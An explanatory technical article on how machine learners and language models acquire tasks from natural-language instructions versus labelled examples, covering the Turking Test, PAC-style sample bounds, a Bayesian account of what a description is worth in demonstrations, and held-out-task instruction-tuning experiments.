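# Learning New Tasks from Natural-Language Instructions and from Input-Output Examples

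## Two ways to give a machine a task

In machine learning, a task is a mapping from inputs to acceptable outputs, such as translating a sentence or returning its fourth word. People can give a machine a task in two ways. They can supply labelled examples, which are inputs paired with correct outputs, and let a learning algorithm infer the rule, or they can state the rule in ordinary language. For decades, only examples worked outside narrow domains. Since about 2020, language models (programs trained to predict text) have become able to perform many tasks from a description alone, and researchers have been studying how this works and what its limits are.

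Take the fourth-word task. As labelled examples it might look like this:

- "Today was a good day" → good
- "Five children are playing a video game" → playing
- "We have a meeting on Sunday" → meeting

A learner with only these pairs could settle on the right rule, or on "return the first word that contains a g", which also fits all three. A fourth pair, "A man sitting on a bench" → on, rules that out, but not some stranger rules. The alternative is to give an instruction, such as "Write the fourth word of the following sentence". Efrat and Levy (2020) use this example in *The Turking Test* and point out that it is more compact than a dozen pairs of sentences and their fourth words. However, the instruction is useless to a machine that does not already know what "fourth" and "word" mean, whereas learning from the pairs requires no knowledge of English.

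### From pairs to descriptions

*Learning from Task Descriptions* (Weller, Lourie et al., 2020) formalizes supervised learning, the method that uses input-output pairs. A task consists of a set of allowable inputs, a set of allowable outputs, and a probability distribution $p(x, y)$ over pairs of the two. The researcher collects pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)$ from one task and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a function $f_\theta$ until $f_\theta(x_i)$ is close to $y_i$. The researcher then tests $f_\theta$ on new inputs $x$ from the same task.

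Weller and colleagues note that most such datasets start from a written description of the task, which human annotators read in order to produce the labels. Researchers then discard the description, so the algorithm has to learn the task from thousands of labels, even though the annotators learned it from a page of text.

Learning from instructions keeps the page. The training set now covers $M$ tasks, and each task $j$ comes with a description $d_j$ as well as its own pairs. The model estimates $p_\theta(y \mid x, d)$, the probability of an output given the input and the description, and training raises

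$$\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_{ij}\mid x_{ij}, d_j).$$

At test time the model receives a description $d$ that belongs to none of the $M$ tasks, with no labelled pairs for it.

Learning from instructions still uses labelled data, and may use more than before. The data now teach the model how descriptions relate to behaviour, so that the next task needs only a description. With one training task ($M = 1$), the description is identical on every example, so a model can reach a perfect training score without using it, and the scheme reduces to supervised learning. Even with many tasks, a model can ignore the descriptions if the inputs reveal the task. For example, if only one training task has product reviews as inputs, the model can recognise that task from the review alone. The number and variety of tasks therefore matter in the way that the number of examples used to. Lou,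 Zhang and Yin (2023) draw the same parallel in their survey, *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, and regard it as a limitation that a system's ability to follow instructions still depends heavily on how many training tasks it has had.

Scoring changes too. Ordinary accuracy averages over inputs. Weller and colleagues first check whether the model does each task well enough, and then report the share of tasks that pass:

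$$c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}(\mu_j \ge c_j),$$

where $M$ now counts the tasks in the test, $\mu_j$ is the model's score on task $j$ and $c_j$ the level that counts as competent. With the bar at 90%, a model that gets 80% of the inputs right on every task scores zero. A model that is perfect on 80% of the tasks and always wrong on the others scores 80%. Their average accuracies are identical, but only the second model can take on a new task and be trusted with it.

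A pretrained model, or base model, has learned to predict text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Instruction tuning applies the $M$-task scheme to a pretrained model by fine-tuning it on many tasks, each stated as an instruction with its inputs and outputs.

In-context learning does not change the model's weights. The user puts an instruction or some demonstrations (inputs paired with their correct outputs) in the prompt, and the model uses them to perform the task. Few-shot prompts contain a few demonstrations, and zero-shot prompts contain none. *Toward Zero-Shot Instruction Following* (2023) credits in-context learning to the 2020 work on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that achieved competitive results from a handful of demonstrations placed before the new input.

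"Zero-shot" describes only the prompt, so a model may translate French zero-shot even if its training data included millions of translated sentences. For claims about new tasks, the relevant term is "unseen task", which means a task that the experimenters kept out of training and used only for testing. Success on unseen tasks is called cross-task generalisation.

### Three senses of "new task"

Tasks kept out of training differ in how new they are. A test task can be a new wording of something familiar, a new combination of familiar parts, or an entirely new rule. Much confusion comes from treating evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

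New wording is the mildest change to a task. Each task in the dataset that Weller and colleagues built is a question asked of many different passages. One is "Can I hike to a waterfall at this national park?" and its paraphrase is "Is there a waterfall to hike to at this national park?" Both map passages to the same answers, so a model that handles both has shown only that it tolerates paraphrase. The dataset also includes a version that changes "waterfall" to "canyon", which keeps nearly all the wording but changes the correct answers. A model that relies on the general wording of a question will handle the paraphrase but fail on the canyon version.

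New combinations are arrangements of known skills that were not in the training data. Weller and colleagues made some by merging questions. For instance, they combined a question about a park's popular tourist spots with another question to ask about the best season for seeing its popular waterfalls. Leonandya, Hupkes and colleagues (2018) give a purer case in *The Fast and the Flexible*. They wrote a tiny language for rearranging coloured blocks, with sentences such as "remove red at 3rd tile". Two verbs, four colours and eleven position words give 88 possible instructions. They trained neural networks on 66 of them, used 11 for tuning and kept 11 for the test, which also used new arrangements of blocks. The best network got 100% of the test cases right, while others with different architectures got between 63% and 79%.

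That perfect score shows real generalisation to unseen instructions, but each one combined a verb, a colour and a position from the same small grammar. When the researchers replaced known words with made-up ones ("red" became "roze"), the network could recover the meaning of the sentences from a few examples, but they saw no evidence of compositional learning, which means building a sentence's meaning from its parts.

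A rule is new to a model if the mapping appears nowhere in its training data. This is easy to arrange for a small network trained on an artificial language, but very hard for a model trained on a large share of the public internet, because nobody can list everything in the training text. "Write the fourth word," for example, is almost certainly not new to such a model. Some experimenters therefore invent their own languages, games or operations.

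### What each form conveys

Instructions are most useful for stating prohibitions. The guidelines for NewsQA, a collection of questions about news articles, prohibited the crowd workers who wrote the questions from beginning them with "why". A learner that sees a thousand good questions will find none that begin with "why", but it can't tell from the sample whether they were banned or are missing for some other reason. Efrat and Levy point out that examples can give such negative information only implicitly.

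A sentence can also state a rare exception directly. If an exception applies to one input in a thousand, a random sample will need about a thousand pairs, on average, before it appears. A sentence can also state a rule exactly, as the letter g showed. How many examples a description can replace is a separate mathematical question.

Examples work better than instructions when a task is hard to put into words. An editor can more easily supply twenty of a newspaper's headlines than explain what makes them sound like that newspaper. One sample record shows the order of the fields, the punctuation and the spelling of the labels, while a description would need a paragraph and would probably leave something out. But examples also contain accidental patterns, and a learner has no way to know which patterns the person intended. Weller and colleagues cite several studies in which supervised systems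 succeeded partly by memorising uninteresting quirks of the training data.

People who write guidelines for crowd workers usually combine instructions and examples, giving a definition, a worked example and a list of things to avoid. Lou and colleagues call these human-oriented instructions, to distinguish them from the short prompts that engineers tailor to a model. They also report that systems that took the instruction and the input as one long string of text tended to miss negations, warnings and limits on the form of the output. Instructions convey these things better than examples do, so these systems lost much of that advantage.

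### Before language models

Leonandya and colleagues trace programs that follow natural-language instructions to Terry Winograd's SHRDLU of 1972, which used hand-written rules to carry out typed requests about a world of geometric figures. Later researchers had machines learn the rules for turning a sentence into a formal expression that a program can execute, a technique called semantic parsing. In an example from Lou and colleagues, the card-game instruction "Move any top card to an empty free cell" becomes a logical formula about cards and free cells.

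Such parsers worked in one domain at a time. SHRDLURN, a block game from 2016, let players use any language, even an invented one, and learned it from their corrections, but people had still coded the basic operations by hand. In 2011 S. R. K. Branavan, David Silver and Regina Barzilay gave the manual for the strategy game *Civilization II* to a program that was learning to play it. The program won more often with the manual than without it, but the manual only supplemented practice at this one game.

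Another line of work began with classification. In 2008 Ming-Wei Chang and colleagues sorted documents into categories without any labelled documents, by comparing the meaning of the category names with the meaning of the texts. The idea soon became known as zero-shot learning. A common example is an image classifier that has been trained to recognize horses and can identify a zebra from the description "a zebra looks like a striped horse".

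In 2019 Wenpeng Yin and colleagues applied the idea to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their method turns each possible label into a sentence and tests whether the input implies it. For example, to find out where a speaker stands on animal rights, the system checks whether a quoted remark implies that the speaker supports them. Weller and colleagues observe that in this kind of zero-shot learning, the classes are new but the task is the same in training and testing. The approach therefore doesn't cover tasks such as extracting a list or writing a question.

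### The Turking Test

By 2020, GPT-3 had made demonstrations in the prompt look like a general way to specify tasks. Efrat and Levy wanted to know whether an instruction without demonstrations would work as well. They named their test the Turking Test after "turkers", who do small paid jobs on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. They had no access to GPT-3, so they tested GPT-2, a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters.

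Each item is a fixed instruction with a slot for a text, and the items come at three levels of difficulty. The hardest reproduce the real crowdwork of writing new examples for SNLI, SQuAD and NewsQA. For SNLI, this means reading a photo caption and writing one statement that must be true of the photo, one that might be and one that cannot be. For SQuAD, it means writing questions about a Wikipedia paragraph. The middle items require listing the nouns in a sentence, sometimes with a condition such as "start with a vowel". The easiest require retrieving the nth word or character.

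The evaluation was generous to GPT-2. The researchers reworded each instruction to get the best performance they could, and they did not penalize an introductory phrase before the answer or irrelevant text after it. They generated text by two methods and reported the better one for each task. College-educated annotators judged the crowdwork and noun outputs, and agreed with one another 98% of the time on a sample of the crowdwork.

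| Task | Outputs that followed the instruction | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI captions | 0.4% | 12% had the right form |
| SQuAD questions | 0.2% | 6% had the right form |
| NewsQA questions | 4.2% | 22% had the right form |
| List all nouns | 9.0% | |
| List nouns that meet a condition | 3.5% | |
| Write the nth word | 2.0% | 6.4% for always writing "the" |
| Write the nth character | 1.3% | 13.8% for always writing "e" |

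The bottom rows are the strongest evidence that GPT-2 didn't understand its instructions. A model could understand a request to write questions about a paragraph and still write bad ones, because the task takes some skill. But fetching the nth word takes one line of code, and GPT-2 did worse than a program that prints "the" every time. Its better score on NewsQA is harder to interpret. The NewsQA instruction contained a worked example and the SQuAD one did not, but the SNLI instruction also contained examples, and GPT-2 did no better on SNLI than on SQuAD. The paper suggests that NewsQA may have been the most open-ended of the three, so that any sensible question on the topic would pass.

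In 24% of the NewsQA outputs, GPT-2 added more news highlights to the list instead of writing questions about them. In 19% of the SNLI outputs, it wrote more instructions. Some outputs were based on the worked example in the instruction instead of the new text, and 49% of the NewsQA outputs contained a type of question the guidelines forbade. Repetition made up 46% of outputs on the nth-word task and 59% on the nth-character task. The pattern of repetition differed sharply between these two tasks, although their instructions were almost identical.

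Most of this is to be expected from a program trained only to continue text. On a web page, a list of highlights usually continues with another highlight, and guidelines with more guidelines. The result is good evidence that a base model of that size did not treat an instruction as something to carry out. It is weaker evidence about instructions in general. Efrat and Levy gave GPT-2 no demonstrations of the nth-word task, so their results don't show whether examples would have worked any better.

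They nonetheless argue that instructions are a strict generalisation of few-shot prompting. An instruction can contain demonstrations, so it can express whatever a few-shot prompt can, and it can add things that demonstrations cannot state, such as prohibitions. This seems right as a claim about what the two formats can hold, but a given model may not use the extra content. Half of the NewsQA outputs, for example, contained forbidden questions. They left open whether a larger model, or one trained on instructional language, would pass, or whether models would need some experience of the world beyond text. Instruction tuning and larger models have since brought substantial progress with text alone.

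The closest current evidence comes from related tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, including 52 that depend on following strict negative or formatting instructions. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated runs and close variants of the same prompt. The prompts are harder for models than they look, because the researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five recent models had failed it at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Several models failed to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a photographed neon sign, which is similar to the nth-character task. Following a simple written instruction is therefore close to routine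 for the leading models, though they still make mistakes.

Smaller models still struggle with character positions. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) gave string tasks to eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. On short strings, the models with at least 27 billion parameters mostly scored above 90% at counting characters, finding a letter, recognising palindromes and picking the longest string. But no model scored above 6.75% when asked for the text between two given character positions in a document of several hundred words, even with four demonstrations in the prompt.

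These models probably understood the request. A likelier cause of their errors is that language models receive text in chunks called tokens, each about three characters long in that study's English inputs, and so have no direct access to individual characters. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, found a similar split in GPT-4o, now an old model, which was 89% accurate at counting how often a letter appears in a word but only about 64% accurate at giving its position. In most of the models they tested, accuracy on positions fell as the token containing the letter grew longer.

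A model can score low on an instruction because it misunderstands the task or because it lacks the skill, and these problems have different remedies. In *StringLLM* (2024), fine-tuning on string-processing tasks raised models' average accuracy by at least 38.8%, which is consistent with the models having understood the requests reasonably well but lacked practice.

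## Theory: how many examples a description is worth

Examples and descriptions both narrow down what a task could be. If a description narrows the possibilities as much as a hundred examples would, it is worth a hundred examples. The simplest way to calculate a description's worth in examples assumes that the learner chooses from a finite list of rules.

### Counting the rules that remain

Suppose a learner has a set $H$ of candidate rules, one of which is correct. It sees some labelled examples, chosen at random from the inputs it will face later, and picks any rule that agrees with all of them. The University of Illinois course notes *Lecture 24* (2025) give a standard theorem for this case. To be sure, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that the chosen rule is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new inputs, it is enough to have

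$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples.

In the proof, a rule is bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. A bad rule agrees with $m$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad rules, so the probability that any of them agrees with all the examples is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the formula.

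With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$ and a million candidate rules, the learner needs $20 \times (13.8 + 3.0)$, or about 337 examples. If a description cuts the list to twenty rules, about 120 examples are enough, which is 217 fewer. Because the number of examples depends on the logarithm of the list's length, each halving of the list saves about 14 examples, whether it removes half a million rules or ten.

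If a description leaves only the correct rule, the learner needs no examples. The formula still gives 60 for $|H| = 1$, but only because it counts every rule on the list as possibly bad. In the proof, examples serve only to eliminate bad rules, and this list has none.

All of this assumes that the description is true. If it wrongly excludes the correct rule, no number of examples will bring that rule back. *Lecture 24* also has a theorem for lists that may not contain a correct rule. It gives the number of examples after which every candidate's error rate on the sample is within $\varepsilon$ of its true error rate:

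$$m = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right).$$

For twenty candidates this comes to 1,337 examples, about four times as many as the learner needed for a million candidates that included the right one. Even with that many examples, the learner can only pick the best candidate on the list, which may still be bad.

The calculation starts from the shortened list, so it also assumes that the learner can interpret the description. Lin, Bharti and Lee (2025), in *In-Context Learning with Hypothesis-Class Guidance*, tested whether a neural network can learn to use such a list. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on prompts that listed candidate rules and then gave examples of one of them. Each rule was a table assigning 0 or 1 to every possible input. After three examples, the networks predicted the next label with about 95%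 accuracy, compared with 80% for networks that got no list.

The lists in that test were new, but the rules on them could have appeared in training. The networks identified the correct rule almost every time when the rules were familiar, but only 80% to 90% of the time when they were entirely new. Training on a wider variety of rules improved accuracy on new ones. After about ten examples, networks trained on 8 rules were 80% accurate with or without the list, while those trained on 32 were 99% accurate with the list and 90% without. The list therefore helped only once the networks had seen enough rules to learn how to use it. As Lin and colleagues acknowledge, real instructions do not list the candidate rules like this.

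### Specificity and reliability

Most descriptions make some rules more plausible than others without ruling any out, and any description may be out of date or meant for a different task. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) handles both problems by treating a description as a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution over tasks that the learner holds before it sees any examples.

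In their model, a description has two properties. Specificity is how little uncertainty it leaves about the task if it is about the right one. Reliability, $p$, is the probability that it is about the right one. If $Q_{\text{desc}}$ is the distribution that the description suggests and $Q_0$ is what the learner would assume with no description, the learner's prior is

$$p\,Q_{\text{desc}} + (1-p)\,Q_0.$$

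Nguyen and colleagues apply this to linear regression to get exact answers. A task is a list of $d$ weights, $w$. Each demonstration consists of $d$ random numbers, $x$, and an output, $y$, which is $w^\top x$ plus random noise with variance 1. With $d = 5$, for example, the task could be pricing houses from five measurements, where the weights determine how much each measurement adds to the price.

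Without a description, each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau_0^2$, which is 10 in the worked examples. A description supplies a guess $m$ at the true weights $w$. If the description is about the right task, each true weight is normally distributed around its guess with variance $\tau^2$. Specificity is the precision $c = 1/\tau^2$, so $c = 100$ means the guesses are typically off by about 0.1. If the description is about the wrong task, $m$ is independent of $w$.

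The value of a description is its effective sample size (ESS), the number of extra demonstrations that would lower the error as much as the description does. Let $R^{\text{desc}}(n)$ be the learner's expected squared error with the description and $n$ demonstrations, and $R^{\text{base}}(t)$ its error with $t$ demonstrations and no description. Find the smallest $t$ for which $R^{\text{base}}(t) = R^{\text{desc}}(n)$. Then

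$$\text{ESS}_n = t - n.$$

For example, if four demonstrations and a description give the same error as fourteen demonstrations alone, the description is worth ten.

### The value of a reliable description

Suppose the description is certainly about the right task ($p = 1$) and there are no demonstrations yet. The learner does best by predicting with $m$. Each of the $d$ weights then contributes an error of $\tau^2 = 1/c$, for a total of $d/c$.

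A learner with $t$ demonstrations and no description has to estimate the weights from the data. If it starts out knowing almost nothing about them, its expected error is $d/(t-d-1)$, for $t$ greater than $d+1$. Setting the two errors equal,

$$\frac{d}{c} = \frac{d}{t-d-1} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = c + d + 1.$$

With $d = 5$ and $c = 100$, the description is worth about 106 demonstrations. Both errors are then 0.05.

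The $c$ in this result is the precision of the guess, and the $d + 1$ comes from the randomness of the demonstrations. If every demonstration were equally informative about every combination of weights, the error would be $d/t$ and the description would be worth exactly $c$. Random inputs give less information about some combinations than others, so the learner needs $d + 1$ more demonstrations to reach the same error. The formula is less accurate for vague descriptions. When $c = 1$ and $\tau_0^2 = 10$, it gives 7, but the true value is 5.9.

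### A one-in-ten chance of the wrong task

If there is a 10% chance that the same description is about the wrong task, its value falls from about 106 demonstrations to 4.7.

With no demonstrations, the learner cannot tell whether the description applies. To minimise its expected squared error, it multiplies the guess $m$ by $p$, and its error is

$$\left[(1-p^2)\,\tau_0^2 + p^2\tau^2\right]d.$$

Making a description more specific reduces only the part of the error that contains $\tau^2$. The other part does not change, and it equals 9.5 when $p = 0.9$, $\tau_0^2 = 10$ and $d = 5$. The error with no description is 50, so the description still helps a lot, but a handful of demonstrations would help as much. Raising $c$ from 1 to 100 makes a fully reliable description about eighteen times as valuable, but it raises the value of a 90% reliable one only from 4.1 to 4.7 demonstrations.

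When the learner starts with very little information, the cap is about $p^2d$ demonstrations. Each of the first $d$ demonstrations determines one more combination of weights, so the error after $t$ of them is about $(d-t)\tau_0^2$. This equals the fixed part of the error, $(1-p^2)d\tau_0^2$, when $t = p^2d$. For five weights and $p = 0.9$, that is 4.05 demonstrations.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that squared error leads to a limit like this even when the distributions are not normal. But the number depends heavily on how the learner is scored. The one task in ten on which the description is badly wrong accounts for most of the squared error. Weller and colleagues proposed scoring the share of tasks done well enough instead. If "well enough" means an average squared error of at most 0.1, a learner that simply trusted the description would pass on about 83% of tasks, and a learner without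 the description would need roughly 80 demonstrations to match it. A small risk that the description is wrong therefore destroys most of its value only when the score heavily penalizes rare, large mistakes.

### Descriptions and demonstrations together

Demonstrations can show whether a description is about the right task. The learner should trust the guess $m$ more if the outputs are close to its predictions, and return to its original assumptions if they are far off. The model does this with Bayes' rule. After 100 demonstrations, the 90% reliable description is worth another 83.5 demonstrations. The rise starts late, with values of 4.6 after three demonstrations, 6.7 after five and 18.5 after eight.

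A vague description behaves very differently, even if it is worth as many examples at the start. All values below are for tasks with five weights.

| Description | Value with no demonstrations | Value after 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Specific ($c = 100$), certainly the right task | 106 | 103 |
| Specific ($c = 100$), 90% likely to be the right task | 4.7 | 83.5 |
| Vague ($c \approx 0.52$), certainly the right task | 4.7 | 0.45 |
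| Specific ($c = 100$) about three of the five weights, certainly the right task | 3.2 | 44.0 |

The partial description in the last row becomes more valuable as the learner sees demonstrations, because they fill in what it leaves out. At first, nearly all the error comes from the two weights it doesn't mention, so knowing the other three precisely makes little difference. That precision starts to matter once the learner has a fair idea of all five. For the same reason, before the learner has seen any demonstrations, a description of four weights is worth only 4.6 demonstrations, while a description of all five is worth 106.

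The description can be worth more demonstrations even as it removes less error. With no demonstrations, the 90% reliable description cuts the error from 50 to about 9.5. After 100 demonstrations, it cuts the error only from about 0.053 to 0.028, but that is worth 83.5 demonstrations because each further demonstration by then reduces the error very little.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend giving demonstrations along with any instruction that may be wrong, so that the model can check the instruction. In their analysis, adding detail to the instruction is mostly wasted effort without such a check.

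### Transformers trained on the toy problem

These values are for an ideal learner that calculates every probability correctly. To see how close a real network comes, Nguyen and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on the regression problem with five weights. The prompt included the guess $m$ but not its specificity or reliability, which the networks had to learn from training. Half of the training prompts left out the description to give an error curve for demonstrations alone.

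The networks came close to the ideal learner. Without demonstrations, they fell furthest short on fully reliable descriptions with $c = 10$, which were worth 14.3 demonstrations to the networks and 16.1 to the ideal learner. In every other case where the test matched the training, the two values were within 0.3 of each other.

Networks did worse when the reliability of descriptions changed between training and testing. Networks trained with 90% reliable descriptions multiplied the guess by about 0.88 even when every test description was correct, and got only 60% of the available value. The opposite change did little harm at first, but networks trained only on correct descriptions never learned to discount a description. When 10% of the test descriptions were wrong, these networks did worse with descriptions than without them once they had six or more demonstrations. Networks trained with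 1% wrong descriptions did not have this problem.

### Language models and stated uncertainty

Pretrained language models have had no such training, so the researchers stated the specificity in the prompt. They also made the task easier. Each prompt contains a few whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60, and the model has to predict the next one. The best prediction is the distribution's mean, which the prompt doesn't give. The description is an added sentence that says which distribution the mean itself was drawn from, such as a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 30.

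The ideal prediction is a weighted average of the description's mean $m$ and the average $\bar y$ of the $n$ numbers shown:

$$\frac{cm + n\bar y}{c + n}.$$

Here $c = 60^2/30^2 = 4$, so the description counts as much as four numbers. If the prompt shows 548 and 431, which average 489.5, the ideal prediction is about 503. If the description gives a standard deviation of 10 instead of 30, $c$ is 36 and the ideal prediction is about 509.

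Nguyen and colleagues ran six models on 200 such tasks. They tested five of them with and without reasoning (working through the problem before answering). They could not switch reasoning off in the sixth, Claude Haiku 5.5. The table shows how many demonstrations the more specific description ($c = 36$) was worth, using the median of the values after one, two and four numbers. The last column gives results for a control in which the prompt understated the precision.

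| Predictor | Without reasoning | With reasoning | With reasoning, precision understated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 34.6 | 34.6 | 13.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.5 | 34 | 15 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.7 | 24 | 8.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 28 | 8.5 |

Without reasoning, no model reached a third of the ideal value. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6, Gemma and Qwen nearly matched the ideal predictor's error. In the middle column, the values for Qwen (34) and gpt-oss-20b (24) use the ideal predictor's error curve, because these two models' own errors without a description never fell low enough for a comparison. gpt-oss-20b sometimes made arithmetic mistakes, such as swapping the two precisions.

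A model could do well here without using the stated precision, since a more specific description also has a more accurate mean. To test for this, the control kept the accurate means that go with $c = 36$ but told the models that $c$ was 4. A predictor that uses the stated $c$ should give the description less weight, and the ideal value falls to 13.7. The values for GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Gemma fell to between 11 and 14, so these models were using the stated precision.

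The gap between the two modes arises partly because a weighted average is hard to calculate without intermediate steps, so models without reasoning may not neglect ordinary instructions to the same degree. For the open-weight models, the two runs also differed in software and other settings. Opus 4.6 gives the cleanest comparison because only its reasoning setting changed. Its value rose from 5.8 to 35.

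The researchers then tested how GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 5.5 handled descriptions that might be wrong. The prompt warned of a 10% chance that the description was wrong, in which case the mean was equally likely to be any whole number from 100 to 999. The score gave correct descriptions a weight of 90% and incorrect ones 10%. The ideal value was 5.0 demonstrations, almost all of it from noticing when the numbers contradicted the description. A predictor that kept 90% confidence in the description regardless of the numbers would have scored only 0.3. With reasoning, Opus 4.6 scored 5.0, GPT-6 Sol 4.8 and Haiku 5.5 3.2. Without reasoning, Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol scored about 1.

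This success depended on the wording of the warning. In another version, the prompt said only that the mean was otherwise "unknown". With that wording and a stated reliability of 50%, GPT-6 Sol gave the description nearly the same weight whether the numbers supported or contradicted it, and Opus 4.6 and Haiku adjusted far less than they did with the full warning. This version has no single correct answer, because judging whether a description is wrong requires some idea of what to expect if it is, and people who write instructions almost never provide one.

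Haiku also had trouble with informal wording. When the description said the mean was about some value, "give or take" some amount, Haiku often just repeated that value, even with reasoning. With four numbers and a vague description, it gave the description a weight of 0.72, where the formula gives 0.20. This is not strictly an error, because "give or take" doesn't specify a probability distribution, but people normally express uncertainty this way.

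### Rules stated in words

One experiment by Nguyen and colleagues again uses a finite list of rules, but comes closer to ordinary instructions. The model sorts messages into folders A and B. Each message has six yes-or-no properties, such as whether it requests a payment or concerns travel. A rule picks two properties and says whether each must be present or absent for a message to go into A, so there are 60 possible rules. A broad note names one of the two properties, which leaves 20 rules. A specific note names both and gives the requirement for one of them, which leaves 2.

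The broad note rules out two thirds of the candidate rules, but it doesn't improve predictions without examples. For any message, exactly a quarter of the 60 rules choose folder A, and so do a quarter of the remaining 20, so the best prediction stays the same. After two sorted messages, the note is worth 1.4 more sorted messages to an ideal predictor. The theorem about finite lists gives a much larger saving. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, cutting 60 rules to 20 reduces the number of examples that suffice from 142 to 120, a saving of 22. But that theorem covers the worst case. In this experiment, the ideal predictor has almost no error left after 32 messages, even without a note.

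In theory, the specific note is worth 3.7 messages at the start and 11.4 after two messages. With reasoning, Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol gained the equivalent of 9.9 and 9.5 messages from the note after two messages, so models can make near-ideal use of a description even when the prompt doesn't state precisions as numbers.

The same experiment also shows how effective sample size can mislead. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol had an effective sample size of 13.5 from the specific note after two messages, which is higher than the ideal predictor's. But its error was 0.130, compared with 0.027 for the ideal predictor. It learned so slowly from examples that it would have needed many of them to match even a mediocre result. Effective sample size compares a model only with itself, so a large value can mean either that the model uses descriptions well or that it uses examples badly.

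### Descriptions of the inputs

A description can also help without containing any information about the rule. Huang and Ge (2025), in *Task Descriptors Help Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, studied regression tasks whose inputs are centred on a different point $\mu$ for each task. The description gives $\mu$ but no information about the weights.

Huang and Ge analyze a simplified transformer with a single linear attention layer, which combines information from different places in the prompt. The description lets this network subtract $\mu$ from each example input and then estimate the rule. Without it, the network cannot fully correct for the position of the inputs, because the correction differs from task to task while the network's weights are fixed. Huang and Ge prove that training, from a suitable starting point, leads to the best solution this network can represent, and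 that this solution's error goes to zero as the number of examples grows. With few examples, the best solution is more complicated and also uses $\mu$ to reduce bias in the predictions.

In experiments with five weights, networks of one, two and three layers all had lower error when $\mu$ accompanied every example. When $\mu$ appeared only once, at the start of the prompt, where an instruction would normally go, the one-layer network did about as well as it did with no description. The deeper networks benefited, and the three-layer network got its best results with this format. The proof does not cover this format or deeper networks.

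An ideal Bayesian learner would gain nothing from this description, because it already sees the inputs and $\mu$ contains no information about the weights. The description's effective sample size would be zero. The description helps the transformer because it saves a calculation that the transformer would otherwise do badly or not at all. Descriptions can therefore be worth more to a limited learner than their information content suggests. An instruction such as "work through the columns from left to right" may help in this way even when the examples already determine the answer.

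### From toy tasks to ordinary instructions

We can't use these results to work out how many examples a particular English sentence is worth. Nobody can measure the specificity or reliability of "summarise this report for a busy manager" in the units of the regression model, and the task has no obvious number of weights. The figures of 106 and 4.7 depend on the choices of dimension, noise and scoring. As in the model, though, detail in an English description may be worth little when the description could be about the wrong task and there is no way to check.

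The theory also leaves out the step of interpreting language. In the regression experiments, the network receives the description as a list of numbers in the same units as the answer. A language model has to interpret an ordinary instruction, and may misread it, overlook a condition or lack the skill it calls for. The regression model also treats a description as either about the right task or entirely irrelevant, whereas real guidelines are often right on most points and wrong on one. Nguyen and colleagues note that covering such cases would require a separate reliability for each part of the task.

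Pretrained models also differ from the learners in the toy tasks in their prior assumptions. Without a description, a toy learner's assumptions are either correct or deliberately vague. A pretrained model gets strong assumptions from its training text, and nobody can write them down. One word may be enough to select a task the model can already do, such as translation, but even a complete description may not be enough if the rule is unlike anything in its training.

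Effective sample size does not depend on the regression model, since it requires only error rates with and without the description. Researchers have made similar comparisons between descriptions and examples on real tasks. In fine-tuning experiments that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a single instruction replaced up to 100 training examples.

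## Experiments that hold out whole tasks

The theory leaves open whether a language model can interpret an instruction for a task outside its training, so researchers test instruction-tuned models on such tasks.

### The design

The researchers start with existing datasets of inputs and correct outputs, and write an instruction for each dataset with slots for the inputs. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) includes one template for natural language inference that reads "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" The correct output is "yes", "maybe" or "no".

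Next, researchers sort the datasets into groups of similar tasks and set some groups aside. They fine-tune a pretrained model on a mixture of the rest, usually limiting the number of examples from the largest datasets so that these don't dominate. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) used at most 30,000 examples from each dataset. Finally, researchers give the model the instructions and inputs of the held-out tasks and score its outputs.

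Labelled examples of the test tasks can still influence the result through small decisions, such as when someone tries ten wordings of an instruction and reports only the one that scores best on those examples. Webson and colleagues avoided this by reporting the median score over all their wordings and by choosing which version of the model to test by its scores on the training tasks. Wei and colleagues also reported an average over wordings, but their headline comparison uses the wording that did best on a separate set of labelled examples.

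### The first benchmarks

For their 2020 dataset, ZEST, Weller and colleagues had crowd workers write about 100 questions on each of three subjects (US presidents, dog breeds and national parks). Other workers altered these to make 1,251 tasks, each with about twenty passages. The researchers trained T5, a pretrained Google model with 11 billion parameters, on 538 tasks and tested it on 599 others. T5 scored at least 90% on 12% of the test tasks. That score is very hard to reach even for people, who are estimated to manage it on 42% of tasks, based on one author's answers to 55 of them.

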